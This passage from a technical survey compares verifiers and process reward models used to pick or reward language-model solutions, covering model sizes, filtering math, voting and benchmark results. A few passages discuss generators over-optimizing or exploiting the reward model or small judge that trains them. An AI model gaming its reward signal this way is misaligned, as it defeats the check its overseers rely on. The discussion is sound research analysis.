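Cobbe and colleagues then varied the generator and verifier sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained very effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suspect that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution instead of checking each solution thoroughly. A small model might learn such signs almost as well as a large one.

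*Math-Shepherd*, by contrast, found that a smaller PRM did worse than majority voting on a larger generator's solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues paired generators with 7 and 70 billion parameters with PRMs of other sizes, and a larger PRM greatly improved a smaller generator's results. They conclude that the verifier should be the more capable of the two models. They also paired 7B, 13B and 70B generators with PRMs of the same size and sampled up to 256 candidates per problem. The PRM beat majority voting at all three sizes, but with more candidates, accuracy kept rising for the 70B pair and tended to fall for the 7B pair, an example of the over-optimization described earlier.

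*Math-Shepherd* also trained its PRMs on solutions from 7B and 13B models, so a 7B PRM scoring a 70B generator was smaller than the generator and had not been trained on its solutions. This data mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the 70B PRM was trained on the same kind of data and did well.

### One attempt or a vote?

Cobbe and colleagues compared their verifiers with a single solution that a fine-tuned model generated by always picking the most likely next token. Majority voting became a standard baseline only later.

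Suppose a generator gets the right answer 40% of the time on half of its problems, and its wrong answers are scattered among many values. On the other half, it gets the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. A single attempt succeeds on 35% of problems overall. Voting among many solutions gets nearly all of the first half right and almost none of the second, for a total of about 50%. A verifier that chooses a correct solution 45% of the time is 10 points better than a single attempt and 5 points worse than voting.

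Something similar happened with a 7B generator that Wang, Li and colleagues had improved by reinforcement learning. It solved 33.0% of MATH problems in one attempt. When a 7B PRM chose among 256 solutions, accuracy was 41.1%, and majority voting gave 42.3%. The PRM gained about 8 points by one yardstick and lost 1.2 by the other. (The single-attempt figure comes from the full test set and the other two from MATH-500, but the researchers found that the two sets give similar results.)

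So both papers can be right. The small verifiers in the GPT-3 experiments might still have beaten a vote. When the generator and verifier were both 6B models, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results from 100 solutions by taking a vote among only the 3 to 5 that the verifier scored highest. The verifier's ranking therefore improved the vote, at least when the two models were the same size.

### When filtering helps

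Improving on a single attempt takes surprisingly little skill. Let $p$ be the share of a generator's solutions that are correct. Using the true positive and true negative rates defined earlier, the verifier accepts a share $p \cdot \text{TPR}$ of all solutions correctly and a share $(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})$ wrongly. The accuracy of the accepted solutions is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

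Filtering helps if this is greater than $p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ and multiplying by the denominator gives

$$\text{TPR} > p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Subtracting $p\cdot\text{TPR}$ from both sides and dividing by $1-p$ leaves $\text{TPR} > 1-\text{TNR}$, or

$$\text{TPR}+\text{TNR} > 1$$

A verifier can improve a generator if the rate at which it accepts correct solutions and the rate at which it rejects incorrect ones sum to more than 1. Accepting solutions at random gives a sum of exactly 1, so the verifier only has to do better than chance. The size of either model matters only through its effect on these rates, which also depend on whose solutions the verifier is judging.

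If a generator is right 60% of the time, 100 solutions include 60 correct ones and 40 wrong ones. A lenient verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.4 accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted solutions is 54/78, or about 69%, even though the verifier misses more than half of the errors.

With the same two rates, the benefit depends on how good the generator already is.

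| Generator's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of accepted solutions (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 39.1 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 69.2 | 9.2 |
| 90 | 93.1 | 3.1 |

The gain is small for the 90% generator because it leaves few errors to remove. A verifier can therefore seem to stop working as generators improve, even if it judges their solutions as well as before.

These gains are modest next to those from voting. If the generator is right 60% of the time on a particular problem, a vote among nine solutions succeeds 73% of the time, even if all the wrong solutions give the same answer, compared with 69% for filtering. The lenient verifier can still improve the vote. If only the solutions it accepts are counted, the success rate rises to about 85%, assuming that its verdicts are independent.

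Sampling more solutions doesn't help a filter as much as it helps a vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* models a system that returns a random accepted solution. With $s$ as the share of solutions that the verifier accepts, the chance of success from $N$ samples is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but the accuracy of the accepted solutions stays the same. For the lenient verifier, success is 66% with two samples, 69% with four, and no higher with more. Choosing the highest-scoring solution can do better, provided the scores separate correct accepted solutions from incorrect ones.

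More samples can even make results worse if wrong answers carry a penalty. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates the best number of attempts for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests as the verifier. Even if compute is ignored, the best number is three or fewer. Further attempts presumably go mostly to problems that the generator can't solve, where they give wrong programs more chances to pass the tests.

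TPR and TNR measured over many problems at once can make a verifier look useful for best-of-N when it isn't. Suppose a generator solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and half the problems are of each kind. A verifier that accepts every solution to an easy problem and rejects every solution to a hard one has a TPR of 0.75 and a TNR of 0.875, and 90% of the solutions it accepts are correct. But it gives the same verdict to every solution to a given problem, so it is useless for best-of-N. To help with best-of-N, a verifier needs a TPR and TNR that sum to more than 1 on individual problems.

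### A 34B verifier for larger generators

Other results in *Math-Shepherd* complicate its advice to use the larger model as the verifier. For MATH, Wang, Li and colleagues used a PRM built on the math-specialized Llemma-34B to judge solutions from generators about twice its size. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with 256 candidates. The weighted vote scores each answer by summing the PRM's scores for the solutions that reach it.

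| Generator | PRM | Majority vote | PRM's top choice | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 67B | Llemma 34B | 45.4 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llemma 34B | 39.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Llemma 34B | Llemma 34B | 44.2 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B after reinforcement learning | Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 43.5 |

The Llemma-34B PRM beats majority voting for both larger generators, by about 25 problems out of 500 for Llama 2 70B but only eight for DeepSeek 67B. Llemma-34B is itself better at solving these problems than Llama 2 70B (44.2% against 39.4% with majority voting), but slightly worse than DeepSeek 67B. This fits the advice to choose the more capable model as the verifier, as long as "capable" means better at mathematics rather than larger.

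The last two rows support the same point. The generator has 7 billion parameters in both, but after reinforcement learning made it better at solving problems, the PRM went from 2.2 points ahead of voting to 1.2 points behind. On GSM8K, the PRM's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the original PRM isn't good enough to supervise the improved generator.

Another possibility is that the generator had learned to exploit this PRM, which supplied the rewards for its training. The same team's 7B ORM provides some evidence against this, because it played no part in that training but also went from 1.3 points ahead of voting on MATH-500 to 1.0 behind. However, the two verifiers were built on the same backbone, so they may share weaknesses.

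In all five rows, the weighted vote does better than either method alone. Even the PRM that scored below majority voting adds 1.2 points when it weights the votes. On GSM8K, where a 70B PRM is already very accurate, adding the vote lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points for the same three large generators. Weighting the vote is probably most useful when the verifier is weak compared with the generator.

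### Which of the two models should be larger?

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) repeated the size comparison with much smaller models. They fine-tuned generators with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions written as Python programs. For each generator, they trained verifiers of all three sizes on solutions labeled by their final answers, so these verifiers are also ORMs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when the verifier chooses among 48 solutions.

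| Generator | One attempt, no verifier | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The 125M verifier adds 3.5 points to a generator ten times its size, and the 350M verifier adds 10.1 points to one nearly four times its size. Small verifiers are useful here, as they were in the GPT-3 experiments. Unlike in those experiments, however, the smallest generator with the largest verifier scores higher (76.1) than the largest generator with the smallest verifier (71.7).

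The likely reason is that size adds little to these generators. After training on so much synthetic data, the 1.3B generator scores only 5.1 points higher in one attempt than the 125M one, so most of the benefit of a larger model comes from using it as the verifier. By contrast, the fine-tuned GPT-3 generators learned from only about 7,500 problems, and the 175B version was far better than the 6B one. The best way to divide a budget between the generator and the verifier therefore depends on how much each would gain from more parameters.

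Zhou, Xu and colleagues give a more recent example of the same tradeoff. On 181 mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to verify solutions from Qwen3-4B was as accurate as using GPT-4o to write the solutions. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens per prompt as the verifier and 483 as the generator.

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues also tested whether a small verifier has to learn from the larger generator's solutions. They paired the 1.3B generator with a 350M verifier trained on the 350M generator's solutions. Accuracy was 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.3% from a 350M verifier trained on the 1.3B generator's solutions. The two generators were trained similarly, which probably makes the transfer easier than between unrelated models.

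One of their examples supports the idea that verifiers rely on coarse signs. In a correct solution about how far a car can travel on a tank of fuel, the verifier's final score was right, but its running scores for individual tokens made little sense. The researchers suggest that the verifier had picked up patterns peculiar to the generator's writing. That may be enough to choose among one generator's solutions, but a PRM has to score each step.

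The baseline here is again a single attempt. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues found that majority voting didn't help their models much, so it probably wouldn't have been a strong baseline for the small verifiers to beat.

### More recent PRMs and stronger generators

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with Llama and Qwen generators of up to 72 billion. With an 8B Llama generator, search guided by the 7B *Math-Shepherd* PRM or either of two 8B PRMs did worse than majority voting, even though these PRMs were about as large as the generator. Search guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs did much better with the same generator and kept improving with more computation. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to PRMs judging solutions unlike those they were trained on.

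The next table gives their MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5 generators. The third column is the accuracy of the best PRM-based strategy for each generator, and the last is the share of majority voting's errors that this strategy eliminated.

| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Best PRM strategy | Errors eliminated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 55 |
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 54 |
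| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 46 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 45 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 38 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 28 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 36 |

The lead over voting drops from 29.2 points for the smallest generator to 4.6 for the largest. Much of this drop is because better generators leave less room for improvement. The share of errors eliminated falls less steeply, from about half to about a third. Picking the best strategy for each generator may make these gains look somewhat larger than a user would get in practice.

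The best strategies could use the 72B PRM, so the table doesn't isolate what a small verifier can do. The 7B Qwen PRM brought the 7B generator to 88.0% and the 72B one brought it to 91.0%, both well above the 83.6% from voting. The researchers also say that a 7B PRM gives strong results with a 72B generator, which contradicts the claim that a smaller PRM necessarily does harm.

Weighted voting helped less in these experiments than in *Math-Shepherd*. In one MATH-500 test, a plain vote scored 86.8%. Choosing the solution that Skywork's 7B PRM ranked highest scored between 83.0% and 85.8%, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores. Weighting the vote by the same scores gave 86.6% to 87.0%, about the same as the plain vote. With the 7B Qwen PRM, every method scored within 0.2 points of the plain vote. The PRM had apparently already guided the search that produced these solutions,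 so using its scores again may have added little.

### Small verifiers as a source of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the natural baseline is the same generator trained without the small verifier, rather than majority voting. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM alongside the generator. It raises the PRM's scores for solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lowers them for the generator's failed attempts. Most of the generator's reward comes from reaching the right final answer, and a small part comes from the PRM.

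The main experiments start the PRM from the same model as the generator. Further experiments use PRMs about half that size. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Generator | Final-answer rewards only | With smaller PRM | With same-size PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.7 | 31.8 (1.5B PRM) | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.4 | 38.7 (1.7B PRM) | 41.6 |

The smaller PRMs still beat training without a PRM, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues stress, but only by 0.1 and 0.3 points, so they keep less than a tenth of the benefit. Taken at face value, this is the clearest evidence against using a verifier smaller than the generator to provide rewards.

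The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each score comes from one answer per problem. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, the same-size PRM's lead over final-answer rewards shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7 for the 3B generator, and from 3.2 to 1.2 for the 4B one. With effects that small, it is hard to tell how much the smaller PRM loses. The comparison also changes both size and starting checkpoint, since the same-size PRM starts as a copy of the generator and the smaller one can't. The lineage experiments described earlier suggest that the starting checkpoint could matter for rewards.

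Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested a much wider range of sizes, in creative writing instead of mathematics. Their verifiers are Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that pick the better of two stories. Some answer directly, while others write out their reasoning first. The generator repeatedly writes pairs of new stories and learns from the judge's choices through DPO, the preference-based method described earlier.

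A separate 32B evaluator compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings like those used in chess. A lead of 136 points means the evaluator should pick the higher-rated generator's story about 69% of the time. The table gives the average rating of each generator's five best training snapshots.

| Generator | Judge | Judge answers directly | Judge reasons first |
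| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | About 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

For judges that answer directly, quality keeps rising as the judge grows larger than the generator. Among judges that reason first, the 8B judge does better than the 14B one. These results therefore give no sign that enlarging a judge stops being worthwhile once it is as large as the generator.

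A judge half the generator's size can be a good choice. An 8B generator with a 4B judge scores higher than a 4B generator with an 8B judge when the judges answer directly (1645 against 1513), but lower when they reason first (1402 against 1488). The GPT-3 and *TinyGSM* results disagree in a similar way. Part of the 8B generator's high rating must also come from the fact that it wrote better than the 4B generator before training.

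A larger generator may exploit a small judge sooner than a smaller one does. With a 4B judge that reasons before judging, the 8B generator's quality peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined. Quality peaked at about 320 steps for the 4B generator and at about 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller generators. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. When the judge is small, it is sensible to check the generator with a different evaluator and stop training early.

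The scaling laws in the paper's title are formulas with six coefficients fitted to 16 results. For judges that answer directly, each doubling of the judge's size is associated with about 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of the generator's size with about 176. The researchers present the formulas as a description of their data, not as a way to predict other cases.

All the ratings also depend on the 32B evaluator, which was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matches 79% of such votes on new pairs. High ratings didn't always mean varied writing. With a 4B generator and a 4B judge that answers directly, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot had the same opening line. A similar PRM experiment in mathematics could measure progress using final answers instead of a learned evaluator.

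### Small verifiers that explain what is wrong

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong with it. The generator then revises its solution, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

Because checking is easier with a reference solution, the researchers could use the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees the reference, and the student learns to produce the feedback the teacher would give. The student is also rewarded for accepting or rejecting correctly. This training needs reference solutions, but unlike the training of most small verifiers described earlier, it doesn't need a larger model.

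The size comparison used Qwen3-8B as the generator and problems that it solves in fewer than 20% of attempts. The table gives accuracy after the final round of revision.

| Verifier | Training | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | None | 20.6 |
| 1.7B | Self-trained | 21.7 |
| 4B | Self-trained | 26.4 |
| 8B | Self-trained | 27.4 |

Without training, the 1.7B and 4B verifiers did no better than the untrained 8B one. After training, the 4B verifier came within a point of an 8B verifier trained the same way, and the 1.7B verifier did about as well as the untrained 8B one. With only about 150 test problems, gaps of one point could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the trained 4B verifier and the untrained 8B one is nearly six points. Qwen3-32B, with no verifier and only one attempt per problem, solves 17.8% of these problems.

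These problems are well suited to a verifier. When a generator is right less than a fifth of the time, its most common answer is often wrong, so majority voting would probably do poorly.

Some of the benefit comes from the explanations, which a discriminative PRM can't provide. To measure this, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the 8B verifier's verdicts with perfectly accurate ones and varied only the feedback. Feedback from an untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2. The trained verifier also did better than the untrained one when it only chose among independent solutions, but that test used verifiers the same size as the generator.

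## How does checking depend on solving ability and on the generator's strength?

A verifier tends to judge better when it can solve the problem itself, and worse when the mistakes come from a strong generator. Neither tendency means a verifier must match the generator's ability. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary language models prompted to write out a check and give a verdict, so it is only indirect evidence about PRMs that score steps in one pass.

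The broadest study is *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used each of 15 models as both a generator and a verifier. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that test reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Every model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a problem's difficulty was measured by how often the 15 models solved it. Each verifier judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible.

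### Why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems

As problems get harder, verifiers accept fewer of the correct solutions. Their TNR shows no clear relation to difficulty.

The likely reason is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one MATH problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same color, and the bags end up alike if he picks either of those two. The probability is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, decided that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, put the probability at 1/5, and rejected the solution. (Even on that reading, the answer would be 1/6.)

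Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such mistakes in thousands of GPT-4o's checks. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained one. The cause of the rest is unknown, although GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some mistakes.

A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, because none matches its own answer, so its TPR is 0. Wrong solutions match its answer half the time, so the verifier's TNR is 0.5. The two rates average 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems, some of which have three options.

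A discriminative PRM doesn't write its own solution, so it can't fail in quite this way, but it also accepts fewer correct solutions on harder problems. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists ProcessBench results in which the 72B Qwen PRM accepts 97.9% of correct solutions on GSM8K and 78.8% on Omni-MATH. Unlike the prompted verifiers, it also catches fewer errors on the harder set (64.8% on Omni-MATH, against 78.7% on GSM8K).

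### Why strong generators' errors are harder to catch

The true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejects, falls steeply as generators improve. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

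Weak generators often make mistakes that a verifier can spot without understanding the problem. When asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. Strong generators more often overlook a case early and reason consistently from there. An analysis of about 99,000 wrong solutions found that contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing answers became less common as generators got stronger.

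Other causes may contribute to the fall from 0.68 to 0.17. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, so they may miss the same errors, although the trend holds for nearly all the verifiers. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because a strong generator makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of the solutions marked wrong may be correct.

The next table uses the filtering formula from the previous section to show how much this weakens filtering. It gives the accuracy of accepted solutions if the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators.

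| Generator's accuracy (%) | With TNR of 0.68 (%) | With TNR of 0.17 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 65.2 | 42.0 |
| 60 | 80.8 | 61.9 |
| 80 | 91.8 | 81.3 |

For a generator that is right 60% of the time, the gain from filtering falls from 20.8 points to 1.9. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, the smaller gain would rise only to 4.4 points, because the verifier would still accept 83% of the incorrect ones. Better generators thus leave fewer mistakes to filter out, and the mistakes that remain are subtler.

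Pairing a weaker generator with a strong verifier can be a good use of compute for the same reason. On problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered the solutions from both, the lead fell to 2.5 points. Over the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-235B and with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. TNR still fell as generators improved. Unlike the other verifiers, the reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems.

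### When does a better solver make a better verifier?

Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. By the rule from the previous section, filtering helps once this average exceeds 0.5.

Across all problems, models that solve more also judge better. On problems of medium difficulty, which 40% to 50% of attempts solve, the relation is nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, which 10% to 30% of attempts solve, balanced accuracy levels off near 0.65. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rises with solving ability, and it rises much more steeply among models that solve more than about 90% of them.

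For example, on problems that 20% to 30% of attempts solve, Qwen3-32B answers correctly about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both have a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 when checking solutions. Zhou and colleagues argue that even the best solvers aren't good enough at these problems to judge solutions reliably. That can't fully explain why the two models check equally well, because Qwen3-32B would have a correct answer to compare with about 1.5 times as often, so something else must cancel this advantage.

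Solving ability isn't enough for accurate checking on easy problems either, because a model that can find the answer may still miss a subtle error in someone else's reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies differ by about 0.1.

A stronger verifier sometimes adds little. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters and found that they gave similar results when problems were very easy, when problems were very hard, and when the generator was strong. Both accept nearly all correct solutions to very easy problems, judge solutions to very hard ones poorly, and miss most of a strong generator's errors.

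In these situations, filtering rarely raised accuracy by more than 10 points with either verifier, and often raised it by much less, so a small gap between the two doesn't show that the 7B model is good enough. If GPT-4o gains two points and the 7B model gains one, replacing GPT-4o loses little accuracy only because neither verifier helps much. On problems that were hard but not among the hardest, GPT-4o had a clear lead, and switching to the 7B model would have given up a substantial gain.

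Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring both verifiers' balanced accuracy on a labeled sample and using the small one if the gap is narrow. It also makes sense to check that the score is well above 0.5 and to take the sample from the generator whose outputs the verifier will judge.

### Is solving the problem necessary for judging it?

Feng and colleagues compared solving and checking on individual problems. They had four models solve the ProcessBench problems, then prompted the same models to find the first wrong step in the benchmark's solutions. The table shows how often each model judged a solution correctly, calculated from their published counts.

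| Model | Problems it solved (%) | Problems it failed to solve (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 69.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2 | 71.8 |

All four models judge solutions more accurately on problems they solved, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this correlation would also appear if some problems were hard both to solve and to judge. Looking at one problem set at a time reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. On MATH alone, Qwen2.5-32B judged 75% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 32% when it hadn't.

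The last column is the best evidence against a strict requirement that a model solve a problem before it can judge solutions to it. QwQ-32B judged nearly 72% of solutions correctly on problems it had failed to solve, though it might have solved some of those problems on another attempt. Even so, judging seems possible without a correct solution. The smaller gaps for the three reasoning models also suggest that written reasoning can partly make up for not knowing the answer.

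Giving the verifier the answer is a more direct test than a correlation. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose the better of two responses. With the correct answer in the prompt, all the models reached about 95% accuracy, regardless of how well they could solve the problems. The researchers conclude that solving ability limits judging ability. However, a model that has the answer often only needs to see which response matches it, so the experiment shows that having the answer is enough to judge well, but not that it is necessary.

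Sun and colleagues also found that the models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Training a 7B model to solve each problem before judging it, with rewards for both, reduced such failures more than twice as much as rewarding only the verdict.

Feng and colleagues tried something similar without training, by showing each model its own solution while it judged. Qwen2.5-32B's average F1 rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (This is the average of their scores on the four problem sets, though they report 63.9.) The same change slightly lowered the scores of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because those models already solve the problem as they check it.

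### Does learning to solve also teach a model to judge?

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model to solve mathematics problems, with no training on judging. Its F1 on ProcessBench rose along with its accuracy at solving. On GSM8K and MATH, most of the rise in F1 came in the first 80 training steps, before most of the gains in solving. They conclude that solving and judging develop together.

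The early jump in F1 may simply reflect the base model learning to give its verdict in the required form, since a base model has had no practice at following instructions.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on instruction-tuned models, which largely avoids this problem. (This isn't the group behind the seven-size PRM sweep.) They used the same collection of 17,000 problems and trained each model in two separate runs, one to solve problems and one to judge its own solutions. The table gives accuracy at judging solutions written by a 7B reasoning model.

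| Model | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to solve problems barely changed the 1.5B model's judging and made the 3B model worse at it. It improved the 7B model's judging almost as much as learning to judge did, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' result for a model of the same size. So solving and judging don't always improve together, and small models in particular seem to need direct training on judging.

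Practice at judging solutions seems to carry over to writing them, as in the earlier experiment with programs. On average over six benchmarks, the models trained only to judge came within 1.5 points of those trained to solve, and two of the three scored higher.

### Reasoning models that rank their own answers

If reasoning models judge steps well, they might not need a separate PRM. Feng and colleagues tested this with Self-PRM, in which a model scores its own solutions and keeps the best one. They compared it with majority voting and with the 72B Qwen PRM on 78 problems from three competitions. The table gives the number of problems solved with 64 candidates, calculated from their percentages.

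| Method | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 64 | 64 |
| 72B Qwen PRM | 64 | 64 |
| Self-PRM | 66 | 66 |
| At least one correct candidate | 73 | 72 |

The 72B PRM does not improve on majority voting for either generator. Self-PRM solves two more problems for each, too few to establish that it is better. Both methods leave at least six solvable problems unsolved.

On selected hard problems, Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 64 solutions each model accepted and measured precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct. For one problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its own solutions, and two were correct, a precision of 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, and ten were correct, a precision of 25.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger solvers judge their own solutions more reliably.

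But DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more correct solutions to that problem, 19 against QwQ-32B's three. Picking at random would have given DeepSeek-R1 a precision of 29.7% and QwQ-32B 4.7%, so both models did worse than chance on this problem. The next table adds up the results for all the hard problems that Feng and colleagues list.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problems | 12 | 14 |
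| Correct share of all solutions (%) | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Solutions accepted | 174 | 202 |
| Accepted solutions that were correct | 6 | 37 |
| Precision (%) | 3.4 | 18.3 |

Self-checking raises the share of correct solutions by a factor of about 1.5 for both models. DeepSeek-R1's higher precision seems to come from solving the problems more often, not from judging solutions better. Both models also reject about two thirds of their own correct solutions, which is a serious loss when there are so few.

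### Trained PRMs on proofs by reasoning models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests trained PRMs on solutions from much stronger generators than ProcessBench does. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier error.

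The table compares PRMs with prompted models. The last column uses the same measure as ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | First-error F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72B Qwen PRM | 89.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| 7B Qwen PRM | 87.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93.5 | 12.7 | 28.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6 | 25.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 96.8 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
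| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 93.0 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 93.1 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 94.4 | 78.7 | 69.7 |

The 72B Qwen PRM, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, drops to 37.3 and accepts nearly four fifths of the wrong steps. PRM training still seems to help, since this PRM scores far above Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model of the same size and generation. But gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller reasoning model that writes out its checks, scores higher than any of the PRMs.

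Size makes less difference than the 4.8-point gap between the two Qwen PRMs suggests. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to choose each PRM's threshold, and their reported percentages are consistent with testing on the other 100, only 18 of which were entirely correct. If so, the 72B model accepted ten of the 18 correct solutions and the 7B model accepted eight. Of the 82 flawed solutions, the 72B model located the first error in 23 and the 7B model in 21. The larger PRM therefore judged only four more solutions correctly, which is weak evidence that it is better.

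Stronger generators explain only part of the drop from 78.3 to 37.3. The problems are also harder, the grading is stricter, and most answers are proofs, whereas PRM training data consists mainly of problems with a short final answer. The step columns are somewhat unfair to PRMs trained only up to the first error, because the experts count everything that depends on that error as wrong. The PRMs still do badly on the first-error column, which avoids this problem.

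The generators in *Hard2Verify* all answered the same pool of problems, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. *Variation in Verification* found the same trend, but the *Hard2Verify* generators are from 2025 and far stronger than any in that study.

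Pandit and colleagues also had each of these three models judge its own steps. On most problems, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. This is a weak test, though, because a model only has to do better than accepting every step, which would be right on just the correct steps and so make the two shares equal.

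### Harder errors or unfamiliar ones?

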